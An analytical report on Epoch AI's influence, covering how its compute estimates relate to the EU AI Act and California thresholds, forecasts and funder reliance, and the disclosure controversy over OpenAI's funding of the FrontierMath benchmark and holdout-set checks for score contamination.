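| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
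|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties for models that may pose "systemic risk" | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety and transparency duties | In force since January 2026 |

The EU defines systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, for example if they make biological weapons easier to develop. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers.

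Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it poses such a risk. California reserves its rule's heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

### Whether the drafters used Epoch's data

The article that sets the EU's 10²⁵ threshold gives no source for the number, though secondary accounts sometimes credit Epoch's data. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a negotiating draft of 6 December 2023, already contained the number two days before the political agreement. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, proposals from the Commission and from Spain, which then held the EU Council's presidency, guided this part of the law.

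The Commission gave its reason for the threshold a few days later, in a set of answers that EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces. It said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 "and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". The Commission cited no data source in that answer either. Techzine reported that, at a press briefing that month, the Commission denied having written the rules with certain companies in mind.

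OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so the Commission must have relied on an outside estimate or on private information. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been consistent with the Commission's claim, but the Commission could also have used details of GPT-4's training that other analysts published in 2023.

The best evidence against a direct role for Epoch is a study of the threshold that its director, Sevilla, and Lennart Heim, another Epoch founder, co-wrote for the Commission's research centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) says only that the EU "likely" chose 10²⁵ to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones. If Epoch had supplied the number, Sevilla would probably have known the reason for it.

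The US executive order and California's SB 53 do not give a source for 10²⁶ either. No publicly known model had reached that level when Biden signed the order.

### What Epoch's work did in the EU's guidance

The documented uses of Epoch's figures in the EU came after the AI Act was passed. In early 2025 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, cited Epoch for the cost of training a model at the threshold, which it put at tens of millions of euros. The figure helped explain to the public why the threshold would single out the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing, but no legal duty depended on it.

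The figure seems to have become outdated quickly. At Grok 4's ratio of cost to compute, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already pointed out in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that many companies had spent more than that on a training run, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

The study by Erben and colleagues had a more direct route into policy, because they belonged to a pool of 15 outside experts who advised the Commission between September 2024 and June 2025. They used Epoch's data for the growth of training compute, its causes and the number of models likely to cross the threshold. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, confirmed that the pool's work informed the July 2025 guidelines.

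Comparing the two documents shows roughly how much the experts changed. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate compute from chips and hours or from parameters and tokens, the same two methods Epoch uses. But these methods were already in wide use, and the guidelines cite a 2020 paper on scaling laws for the second. Erben and colleagues also suggested allowing a margin of error, and the Commission set one of 30%.

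The Commission disagreed with the experts on other points. The experts leaned against counting the computation used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by other models), though they acknowledged that the Act's preamble mentions it. The Commission counts it unless the data are publicly accessible. The experts also recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, but the guidelines kept it at 10²⁵. The Commission can change the threshold only through a separate legal act.

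### Why an Epoch estimate can't settle a legal question

A developer's legal total can be much higher than the figure in Epoch's database, because of the rule on synthetic data. Suppose a company uses a model with 400 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of private training data. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so

2 × (400 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

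If the company then trains a smaller model on the best tenth of that text, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the legal total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes the compute used to generate the discarded text. An outsider who knew only the smaller model's size and training data would estimate its compute at less than a third of the threshold.

The Commission doesn't require a company to count other work that contributes to a model, such as failed experiments or the original training of a larger model from which a smaller one learns. This officially answers a question that Epoch had left open, at least for EU law.

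Epoch's estimates are also imprecise. Even when Epoch labels an estimate "Confident", the true figure may be anywhere from a third of the estimate to three times it, a much wider margin than the Commission's 30%. An estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore good evidence that a model is above the EU's threshold, while one of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is little more than a reason to ask the developer.

Regulators could still use such estimates to find models that nobody has declared. Erben and colleagues suggested inferring compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch does for secretive developers, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Better algorithms could also explain a high score, so the method can't prove a breach.

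### How quickly models outgrow a threshold

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 12 × ln 10 / ln g months to increase tenfold. At 4.4× a year, one of Epoch's rates for notable models, that is 12 × 2.303 / 1.482, or about 19 months. At 4× a year it is 20 months, and at 5× it is 17.

The real interval was a little longer, at 23 months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the first model that Epoch put above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Either way, a threshold that covers only the largest models today will, within about two years, cover models with a tenth of the compute of the largest model at that time.

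Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. It first projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of a run. It then divides compute among the year's other models roughly as in past years, adjusting for how many are likely to be near the frontier, and counts the models above the threshold.

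| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

These counts include only notable models with their own new training run. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, count as one, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that treated each released version as a separate model would have more models to oversee. The forecast will be hard to check, because companies now disclose so little that many models above 10²⁶ FLOP may never appear in Epoch's data.

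The number of models above the lower EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is even harder to forecast. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to project it for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 models to 2,007. A regulator could hardly plan its staffing around ranges that wide. The projection does support the simpler point that a fixed threshold soon covers many models that are no longer at the frontier.

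Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, projected that the largest models in 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of publication. With Grok 4 as the baseline, that would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 50,000 times the EU's current threshold.

### Raising the threshold or lowering it

Erben and colleagues wanted the EU's threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to be reviewed twice a year. One way to keep it up to date would be to set it at a tenth of the largest known training run. For Grok 4, that rule gives 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the level the experts recommended. The threshold would also stop rising if companies stopped disclosing their largest runs, as they largely have since Grok 4. The experts also warned that companies might time disclosures to influence the threshold.

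Epoch's data can also support the opposite change. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year, so a regulator who wants to catch every model with a given dangerous ability should lower the threshold over time. A regulator who wants to cover only frontier models should raise it. The measurements show how fast the threshold would have to move in each case, but lawmakers still have to decide what it is for.

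Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a legal news service, that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier abilities with less compute. He said the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should add benchmarks to it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

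Some critics doubt that a better number would solve the problem. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argued that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as training techniques change and developers build models on each other's outputs. This is a fair criticism of using compute alone. Compute still has one advantage over a benchmark, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when a regulator has the most time to prepare.

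The dispute also shows how hard it is to separate informing policy from recommending it. Epoch AI's ban on policy recommendations still lets it point out, as its own forecast did, that a rule's scope will stay limited only if the threshold rises. Sevilla went further in the study for the Commission, which openly recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The study states that being an author implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by the author's employer, so Epoch did not formally break its policy. That distinction might not convince a developer just under the new threshold or a campaigner who wanted a lower one.

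### Forecasts that share their inputs

Forecasters use Epoch's figures more directly than lawmakers do. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, along with supporting forecasts. The "takeoff" forecast estimates how fast AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and Epoch AI lists it among the publications that cite its work.

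The group's next model covered both timelines and takeoff. One of its parameters was the recent rate of software progress, meaning how much developers gain from better methods instead of more compute. Eli Lifland, one of the group's researchers, said the team had used the Epoch Capabilities Index to work out that rate.

That rate is one of the least certain quantities derived from Epoch's data, as the wide spread of Ho and colleagues' results showed. An error in the rate could also compound, because in a takeoff model AI systems speed up the research that improves the next systems. How informative a forecast based on such a rate is therefore depends on the range of values the forecasters try.

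Growth in training compute is a safer input, and people can agree on it while disagreeing about almost everything else. For example, one forecaster might think transformative AI needs a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP and another might think it needs 10³², but both would start from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4.

| Growth in compute | Years to reach 10²⁹ FLOP | Years to reach 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
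| 5× a year | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| 4× a year | 3.8 | 8.8 |

Changing the growth rate moves the first forecast by six months and the second by a little over a year. The forecasts are at least four years apart because they assume different amounts of compute are enough, and no record of past training runs can show which amount is right. A forecaster who expects growth to stop, or who thinks compute isn't the main obstacle, can get a much later date from the same data.

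This may be why Epoch has readers with different aims. Its 2025 testimonials came from a safety researcher at Redwood Research, a national security analyst, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, which promotes faster technological progress, and a scientist at Google DeepMind. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI described Epoch as "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles in Washington. The testimonials are evidence that people on several sides use Epoch's work, but Epoch chose which ones to print, so they may leave out people who distrust it.

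### A funder guided by evidence it pays for

Luke Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving, too, often takes the numbers for its timelines analysis from Epoch's reports. The funder therefore pays for measurements that help it estimate when powerful AI will arrive, and it uses that estimate to decide how to spend its money, including on groups like Epoch.

Organisations routinely pay for research before they make a decision, and there is nothing illogical about a funder of Epoch doing the same. The reasoning would be circular only if Epoch based its findings on what the funder expected.

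The more realistic danger is that the funder mistakes Epoch's results for independent confirmation of its own views. Epoch's early research built on forecasting models by the funder's staff, including Ajeya Cotra, who later joined Epoch's board. If the funder and Epoch both focus on compute because they started from the same theory, new compute data will make their forecasts more precise but won't show whether the theory is right.

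Epoch's mild incentive to find fast progress matters little for its growth rate estimates, because changing the rate from 4× to 5× a year moves the nearer forecast above by only six months. Judgements about which obstacles matter, or which abilities count as progress, are harder to check and could move a timeline much further.

Coefficient Giving could reduce the problem cheaply. It could pay a separate team to re-estimate the few parameters that most affect its conclusions, without first showing the team Epoch's estimates. It could also publish the timelines analysis with a source for each parameter, so that outsiders could see how much of it depends on Epoch.

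### The case for shared data

Epoch AI presents its work as "a shared scientific foundation" for decisions about AI. Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Good decisions about AI depend partly on facts about its inputs, abilities and effects.
2. Many of the people who make these decisions don't have the facts.
3. Epoch can estimate the facts accurately enough to help.
4. People with different aims will accept the estimates and act on them.
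5. Better-informed decisions will, on the whole, be better for society.

The compute thresholds are evidence that lawmakers need facts, because a lawmaker who doesn't know how fast compute grows can't tell whether a rule will cover five models or five hundred. There is equally good evidence that public information is lacking, since the Commission had to set a threshold around GPT-4 when OpenAI had not disclosed the model's compute. Most of the disagreement is about accuracy, influence and benefit.

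**Errors in a common source.** Errors in Epoch's data can carry over into the work that relies on it. The study for the Commission, the funder's timelines and the AI Futures Project's forecasts all draw on Epoch. Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical report, does so "extensively", according to Rishi Bommasani, who works at the institute that publishes it. A reader who finds similar growth rates in several of these places may wrongly think that several groups measured them independently.

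Epoch's defenders can reply that without a public database, each group would make its own rough guesses, and few would publish their working. Anyone can inspect Epoch's entries, and a correction can help everyone who uses them.

The reply is right about individual records but too optimistic about corrections. A user who copied a figure into a report two years ago may not notice that Epoch has since changed it, and the Commission's cost estimate shows how quickly even a correct figure can become outdated. Users can protect themselves by giving the date of the data and by checking important numbers against a source that doesn't use Epoch, such as a company's accounts.

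Epoch counted 107 notable mentions in the media and in reports in 2025, including a Federal Reserve note on AI competition and the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*. This count doesn't measure influence, because it treats a figure that a whole argument depends on the same as one mentioned in passing. A stricter test is whether a decision would have been different without Epoch.

By that test, the evidence is strongest for forecasts, since changing a parameter changes a model's output. There is also good evidence from Germany. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center said that the center's report on the country's AI computing strategy relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters, and that the report informed conversations with senior policymakers. There is no such evidence for the EU's threshold, and as of April 2026 the Commission had not followed the expert advice to raise it.

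Advice seldom leaves a written record. In 2025 Epoch's staff briefed members of the US Congress, congressional aides and British officials working on AI, who would not be expected to cite what they learned. A lack of citations is therefore not a reason to dismiss Epoch's influence, but the briefings aren't evidence of a large effect either. A donor who pays for better policy should ask for examples of decisions Epoch influenced and the names of people who can confirm them.

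Good data can make AI companies and their investors more effective, as well as their regulators. Epoch acknowledges that its work on benchmarks, scaling laws and the obstacles to larger training runs may help advance the technology. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said the company uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to understand its internal models, and was trying to extend it to forecast dangerous abilities. The method could therefore help the company both decide what to build and identify risks in its existing models.

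The usual reply is that publishing estimates helps outsiders more than it helps leading companies, which already know their own compute, costs and test results. This is convincing for the database of models, because Epoch mostly reconstructs what the developers know. It is less convincing for investors, who often lack inside information and can use Epoch's trends to decide where to invest. It is weakest for new benchmarks, because a hard test with reliable answers gives developers a new way to find out which changes improve their models.

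## How OpenAI came to fund FrontierMath, and who was told

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and received most of the problems with their solutions. Epoch launched the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. The dispute that followed is the best available evidence of how Epoch behaves when a client's terms conflict with openness.

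### Problems that a computer can mark

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a set of hundreds of original math problems that Epoch developed with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. None of the six models Epoch tested at launch could solve more than 2% of the problems.

The problems were unpublished, so a model could not have learned the answers from its training data. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, usually a whole number or an object such as a matrix, so Epoch can mark hundreds of attempts without asking an expert to read a proof. The problem writers also had to keep the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics below 1%.

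One of the sample problems that Epoch published asks for a polynomial p(x) whose highest power is x¹⁹. The equation p(x) = p(y) describes a curve, which for a typical polynomial has two pieces, the straight line x = y and one other. Here the curve must have at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. A few more conditions on the coefficients leave only one candidate, and the answer is its value at x = 19, a 25-digit number. Trying polynomials at random would not find the candidate, but someone who knows the relevant theory can work out that it is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, one of a standard family, and then calculate the value in seconds.

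Such problems are expensive because few people can write or check them. An author has to turn specialist knowledge into a new question with a single checkable answer and no shortcut to it. Other experts then review it for errors, ambiguity and difficulty. When Epoch had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 problems still needed correcting.

The essay *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* puts the problem writers' pay at around $300 to $1,000 a problem. For 300 problems, that comes to between $90,000 and $300,000, before the cost of reviewers, staff and computing. Epoch later offered far more for the hardest set, Tier 4. It would pay $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model couldn't solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. If all 50 problems in that set earned the reward, Epoch paid $375,000.

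### From a pilot to an apology

Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided technical expertise as well as money, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI commissions 300 problems |
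| September 2024 | Epoch hires Elliot Glazer, later its lead mathematician, to work on the benchmark |
| November 2024 | Epoch publishes the FrontierMath paper and announcement, naming no sponsor |
| 20 December 2024 | Epoch adds a line to the paper thanking OpenAI; on the same day, OpenAI announces its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of 25% |
| January 2025 | A contractor called "Meemi" complains on the discussion site LessWrong; Tamay Besiroglu apologises for Epoch |
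| Soon afterwards | Epoch publishes its formal clarification of the terms |
| June 2025 | Sevilla promises that Epoch will own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access |

In the line it added in December, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not disclose in that line that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions.

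Meemi's main complaint was that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding, even after the o3 announcement. Meemi also described Epoch's security rules for contributors, who signed confidentiality agreements and were not allowed to email about the problems or type them into online editors. The mathematicians followed these rules to keep the problems from leaking, but Epoch gave most of the problems and solutions to OpenAI.

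Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors. Meyer (2025) covered the story for Fortune on 21 January in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

### What OpenAI's money bought

The formal clarification and Besiroglu's reply together give these terms for the 300 commissioned problems:

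| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns all 300 problems |
| Solutions | OpenAI has the solutions to all but 50 problems, the holdout set |
| Questions in the holdout set | OpenAI receives these too, without the solutions |
| Testing | Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results |
| Sharing | Epoch can't give the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission |
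| Naming the sponsor | Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement publicly |
| Training | OpenAI promised verbally not to train models on the problems |

Besiroglu wrote about the holdout set as though it already existed. But at about the same time, Glazer said Epoch was still developing it, and Epoch AI confirmed in its clarification that the set was unfinished. Epoch therefore had no finished holdout set when OpenAI announced o3's score.

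The set was also weaker than it could have been, because OpenAI had the questions and could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them. There is no evidence that it did, but Epoch could have ruled this out by withholding the questions too.

### Two accounts of the contract

In his apology, Besiroglu said the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from revealing both the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI took more of the blame in its formal clarification, acknowledging that the contract had left it free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

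Both statements can be true. The contract may have stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI while allowing it to mention an unnamed AI company. This would fit Besiroglu's statement that Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming the lab. But anyone who read only his apology would have thought that the contract explained Epoch's silence. The contract explained why contributors didn't hear OpenAI's name, but not why many of them never heard that there was a corporate sponsor at all.

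In June 2025, Sevilla wrote for Epoch AI that Epoch had disclosed the OpenAI funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. Taken literally, this means Epoch named OpenAI to some contributors, which contradicts Besiroglu, but Sevilla was more likely summarising loosely. Even so, Epoch evidently answered contributors who asked about the funding and did not otherwise raise the subject.

The public record doesn't show whether that was a deliberate way to avoid losing contributors or poor coordination, which could have happened if the staff who recruited mathematicians had not taken part in the negotiations with OpenAI.

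### Epoch did not tell the contributors

Epoch was right to concede this complaint. Many people take the decision to help an AI company seriously, and the mathematicians could not make that decision without knowing that one was involved. Some might have refused because they worry about the risks of AI. Others might have asked for more money, since people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than from a wealthy business.

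One contributing mathematician said in a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that it had been clear from the start, "reading between the lines", that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. The mathematician thought the project had a worse balance between safety and speeding up AI than their other research, and drafted a withdrawal email but never sent it. They later thought staying was the right decision because they had learned from working on something with a direct impact, even if it was unclear whether the impact was good.

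At least one contributor worked out roughly what was going on and did not regret taking part, which is the best evidence in Epoch's favour. But the same person nearly left because of a guess, which counts against Epoch. Contributors who guessed wrong, or who assumed that a nonprofit's benchmark had nonprofit funding, did not get to decide whether to leave over it. According to Meemi's post, most contributors thought that only Epoch would use their work.

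Another contributor saw little value in putting OpenAI's promise about training into writing. They asked how anyone could check that the company had kept it, and pointed out that developers often train on data without noticing.

### The public learned late, and in two stages

Epoch's reply on this point is stronger. It asked OpenAI for permission to reveal the partnership before the November launch, and it published the news as soon as OpenAI agreed. Under the contract it had signed, Epoch could not have named OpenAI earlier.

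But Epoch had agreed to that contract, and it could have delayed the launch until it got permission. For about six weeks, it presented FrontierMath to journalists and researchers as a new and secure test without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. OpenAI had reason to prefer this timing, because a record on a benchmark is better publicity when the benchmark looks independent than when the company is known to have paid for it.

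The second delay is harder to excuse. Epoch was free to name OpenAI from 20 December, but it did not explain who owned the problems and who had the solutions until about a month later, after Meemi's post. This was the information readers most needed to interpret o3's score, because many companies sponsor research without seeing the test problems. Epoch admitted the omission but gave no reason for it.

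Some critics distrusted the whole exercise because of the secrecy. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI should reveal its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. Meyer had asked OpenAI whether it used its access when training o3, but OpenAI had not responded when the article appeared. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the affair the "collapse" of FrontierMath and said that OpenAI had secretly paid for the benchmark and received privileged access in return.

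Romer was right about the payment and the access, but the benchmark did not collapse, and it suffered less than Epoch's reputation for openness. Epoch was still updating FrontierMath in 2026, and other AI companies have since paid Epoch to run their models on it.

### OpenAI got what its competitors could not

Companies normally own the work they commission, as Epoch pointed out. Epoch also kept the right to test every company's models, so a competitor could still get a score, but not the problems themselves.

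This matters even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on them, because a company can also use a hard benchmark to guide development by testing successive versions of a model on it in-house. A competitor that gets one score from Epoch after its model is finished learns how well the model performs, but not which changes improved it.

The promise that Besiroglu described covered training but not this kind of repeated testing. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, later said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This assurance was much broader, but it covered only two models, and outsiders could not check it. OpenAI's access was unfair to other developers even if the company never used it, because no other developer had it.

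### What Epoch promised, and what it did

In the formal clarification, Epoch promised to tell the public and all contributors about industry funding and access to data, and to tell contributors before they took part. In June 2025, Sevilla made a further pledge on ownership and equal access. Epoch's later mathematics benchmarks are a good test of whether it kept these promises.

| Benchmark | Money | Owner | Access |
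|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, the original set | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI alone has all 290 non-public problems and 237 of the solutions |
| Tier 4, 2025 | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI | OpenAI alone has 28 of the 48 non-public problems, with solutions |
| Open Problems, 2026 | Schmidt Sciences; fees from OpenAI | Epoch | Anyone can read the problems and pay for the answer-checking programs |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 2026 | No sponsor named | Problems and code are public | Open to all |

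The access counts come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. They describe the benchmark before a June 2026 update, which corrected many of its problems and removed others. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the new version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Epoch disclosed the Tier 4 commission in the same statement in which it promised to do better. In May 2025 it brought about 30 mathematicians to Berkeley to finish the problems. Epoch stated on the event's website that OpenAI was paying and could see the problems, apart from a held-out set, so anyone considering an invitation could find out who would benefit. This is a clear improvement on 2024, although it doesn't show what Epoch told earlier contributors to Tier 4.

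Epoch also improved the holdout set for Tier 4, keeping back both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 non-public problems (42%). For Tiers 1–3, it had kept back only the solutions, for 53 of 290 problems (18%).

However, Tier 4 did not make access more equal, because OpenAI was again the only AI company with access to the problems. Sevilla's promise applied to future benchmarks, and he openly listed Tier 4 as an exception, so Epoch did not break its word. But Epoch had criticised its own arrangement with OpenAI while carrying out another of the same kind.

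**Open Problems.** In January 2026 Epoch launched the pilot that Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, had paid for. It had 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. By July it had 50, as Bogaart and colleagues reported. No solutions existed for a sponsor to see. The valuable part is the verifiers, programs that check whether a proposed answer works. For example, one problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. Nobody knows how to find one, but a computer can quickly check a candidate.

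Epoch sells access to the verifiers. When the pilot launched, Epoch committed in *FrontierMath* to grant access uniformly and give no buyer exclusive rights. If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who proposed the problem, and all three have the right to publish it jointly. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and that OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026.

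Epoch has done what Sevilla promised on ownership. It has also kept to the terms on equal access, but so far OpenAI again has a tool that its competitors lack. This time, they can buy it too. Those that don't buy it can email a solution to Epoch, which will try to run the verifier for them. Epoch has not published the price, so outsiders can't tell whether a university or a small company could afford it, or whether every buyer would pay the same.

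Privileged access is also less of a problem here. A company with access to a verifier would have a real advantage, because it could check thousands of attempts automatically. But if an attempt succeeds, the company has solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve, and anybody can examine the solution.

**FrontierMath Erdős**, a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, goes furthest towards equal access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) links to the problems and to all the code for running the test, so every company starts with the same material. The announcement names no funder, although Epoch used more than $220,000 worth of computing on attempts by a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. There was no sponsor to name if Epoch's general grants covered this, but readers should know if OpenAI provided the computing for free.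 A sentence explaining who covered it would have been in keeping with Sevilla's promise to name funders.

When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment and the free computing credits beside the results in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It added that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the results however the model performed.

Epoch has kept its promises on disclosure and ownership, with small gaps. It began giving companies equal access with the 2026 benchmarks, but not to the original FrontierMath, which it can't open to other companies without OpenAI's permission.

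### Terms to settle before taking a developer's money

A benchmark maker has the most bargaining power before it signs with a sponsor. Epoch had already approached several funders by the time it agreed terms with OpenAI, so it may not have felt able to insist on much. Some of the conditions below could drive a sponsor away, but most would be little burden to one acting in good faith.

- Tell every contributor, in writing and before they start, who is paying and who will see their work. Epoch waited for contributors to ask.
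- Don't give the sponsor a veto over disclosure. If it needs secrecy for a while, the contract should end the secrecy no later than the day the benchmark comes out. OpenAI's permission arrived about six weeks after that.
- Disclose the money, the ownership and the access to data together. Epoch's thank-you in December 2024 covered only the sponsor's "support".
- Put limits on use in writing, and include repeated testing during development as well as training. OpenAI's promise to Epoch was verbal and covered only training.
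- Finish the holdout set before handing over anything else, and keep back the questions as well as the solutions. Epoch was still preparing its holdout set when OpenAI announced a record.
- Require the sponsor to wait for an independent check before it announces a score. Glazer had to tell the public that Epoch could not yet vouch for o3's result.
- Keep ownership, and sell every developer the same access at a published price. Epoch now does this for Open Problems, except that it doesn't publish the price.
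- Keep the right to test any company's models and publish the results. Epoch secured this in its first contract with OpenAI, and without it the sponsor could have blocked an unflattering comparison.

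## Checking whether FrontierMath scores can be trusted

OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's solutions, so a high score by one of its models could partly reflect that access. Epoch's published comparisons show no clear sign of this, although only a large effect would have been noticeable. Errors in the problems mattered more, and by late 2026 the leading models had nearly solved the corrected benchmark.

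### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

In December 2024 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath in "aggressive test-time compute settings", while every other available model scored below 2%. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers. OpenAI released o3 the following April. On 18 April Epoch published its own result for the released model, which scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

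Three things had changed between the two tests:

- **The model.** OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.
- **The computing budget.** The December version had more computing behind it. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Epoch's own budget was fairly tight. In November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models kept running out.
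- **The problems.** OpenAI used an early version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch used 290.

Much of the drop must come from the model or its budget, because the change of problems can't explain all of it. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 45 and o3 had failed every added problem, it would still have scored 16%. Chance doesn't explain the drop either, since the sampling error on Epoch's result is only about 3.5 points either way.

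Letting a model try each problem many times can greatly raise its score. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run, but 46% at least once in 32 runs, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. A developer with a good way to choose among the model's answers could capture part of that gain.

OpenAI probably got the score it announced. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the company had also published a lower result in December, which was in line with Epoch's. But the headline figure was for a system that customers couldn't buy, and most people who heard it had no way of knowing that.

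Epoch's own scores can also be inaccurate. When it tested Grok 4 on Tier 4, technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked those answers wrong. Grok 4's score of 2% may therefore be a little too low.

### What a holdout set can detect

A holdout set provides a direct test of whether OpenAI's access has raised its models' scores. If a model has learned the solutions its developer holds, it should do better on those problems than on the ones whose solutions Epoch kept back. Scores on two groups of problems will rarely be identical, so the gap is evidence of this only if it is larger than chance would usually produce.

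For the 300 problems in the original contract, with 50 held out and a true score of 25%, the calculation is:

1. The standard error of the gap is √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where p is the true score and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups.
2. With p = 0.25, n₁ = 50 and n₂ = 250, this is √(0.1875 × 0.024) = 0.067, or 6.7 points.
3. Chance produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only about one time in twenty, so a gap has to exceed 13 points to stand out.

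Tier 4 has 20 held-out problems and 28 others, so the gap between scores on the two groups must be larger to give a clear statistical signal, about 25 points, or 26 if the true score is 30%. OpenAI's models could have gained about 30 correct answers on the original set, or 7 on Tier 4, without producing such a signal.

Epoch has published the split for three OpenAI models, in posts including *FrontierMath Tier 4* (October 2025) and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

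| Model | Set | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
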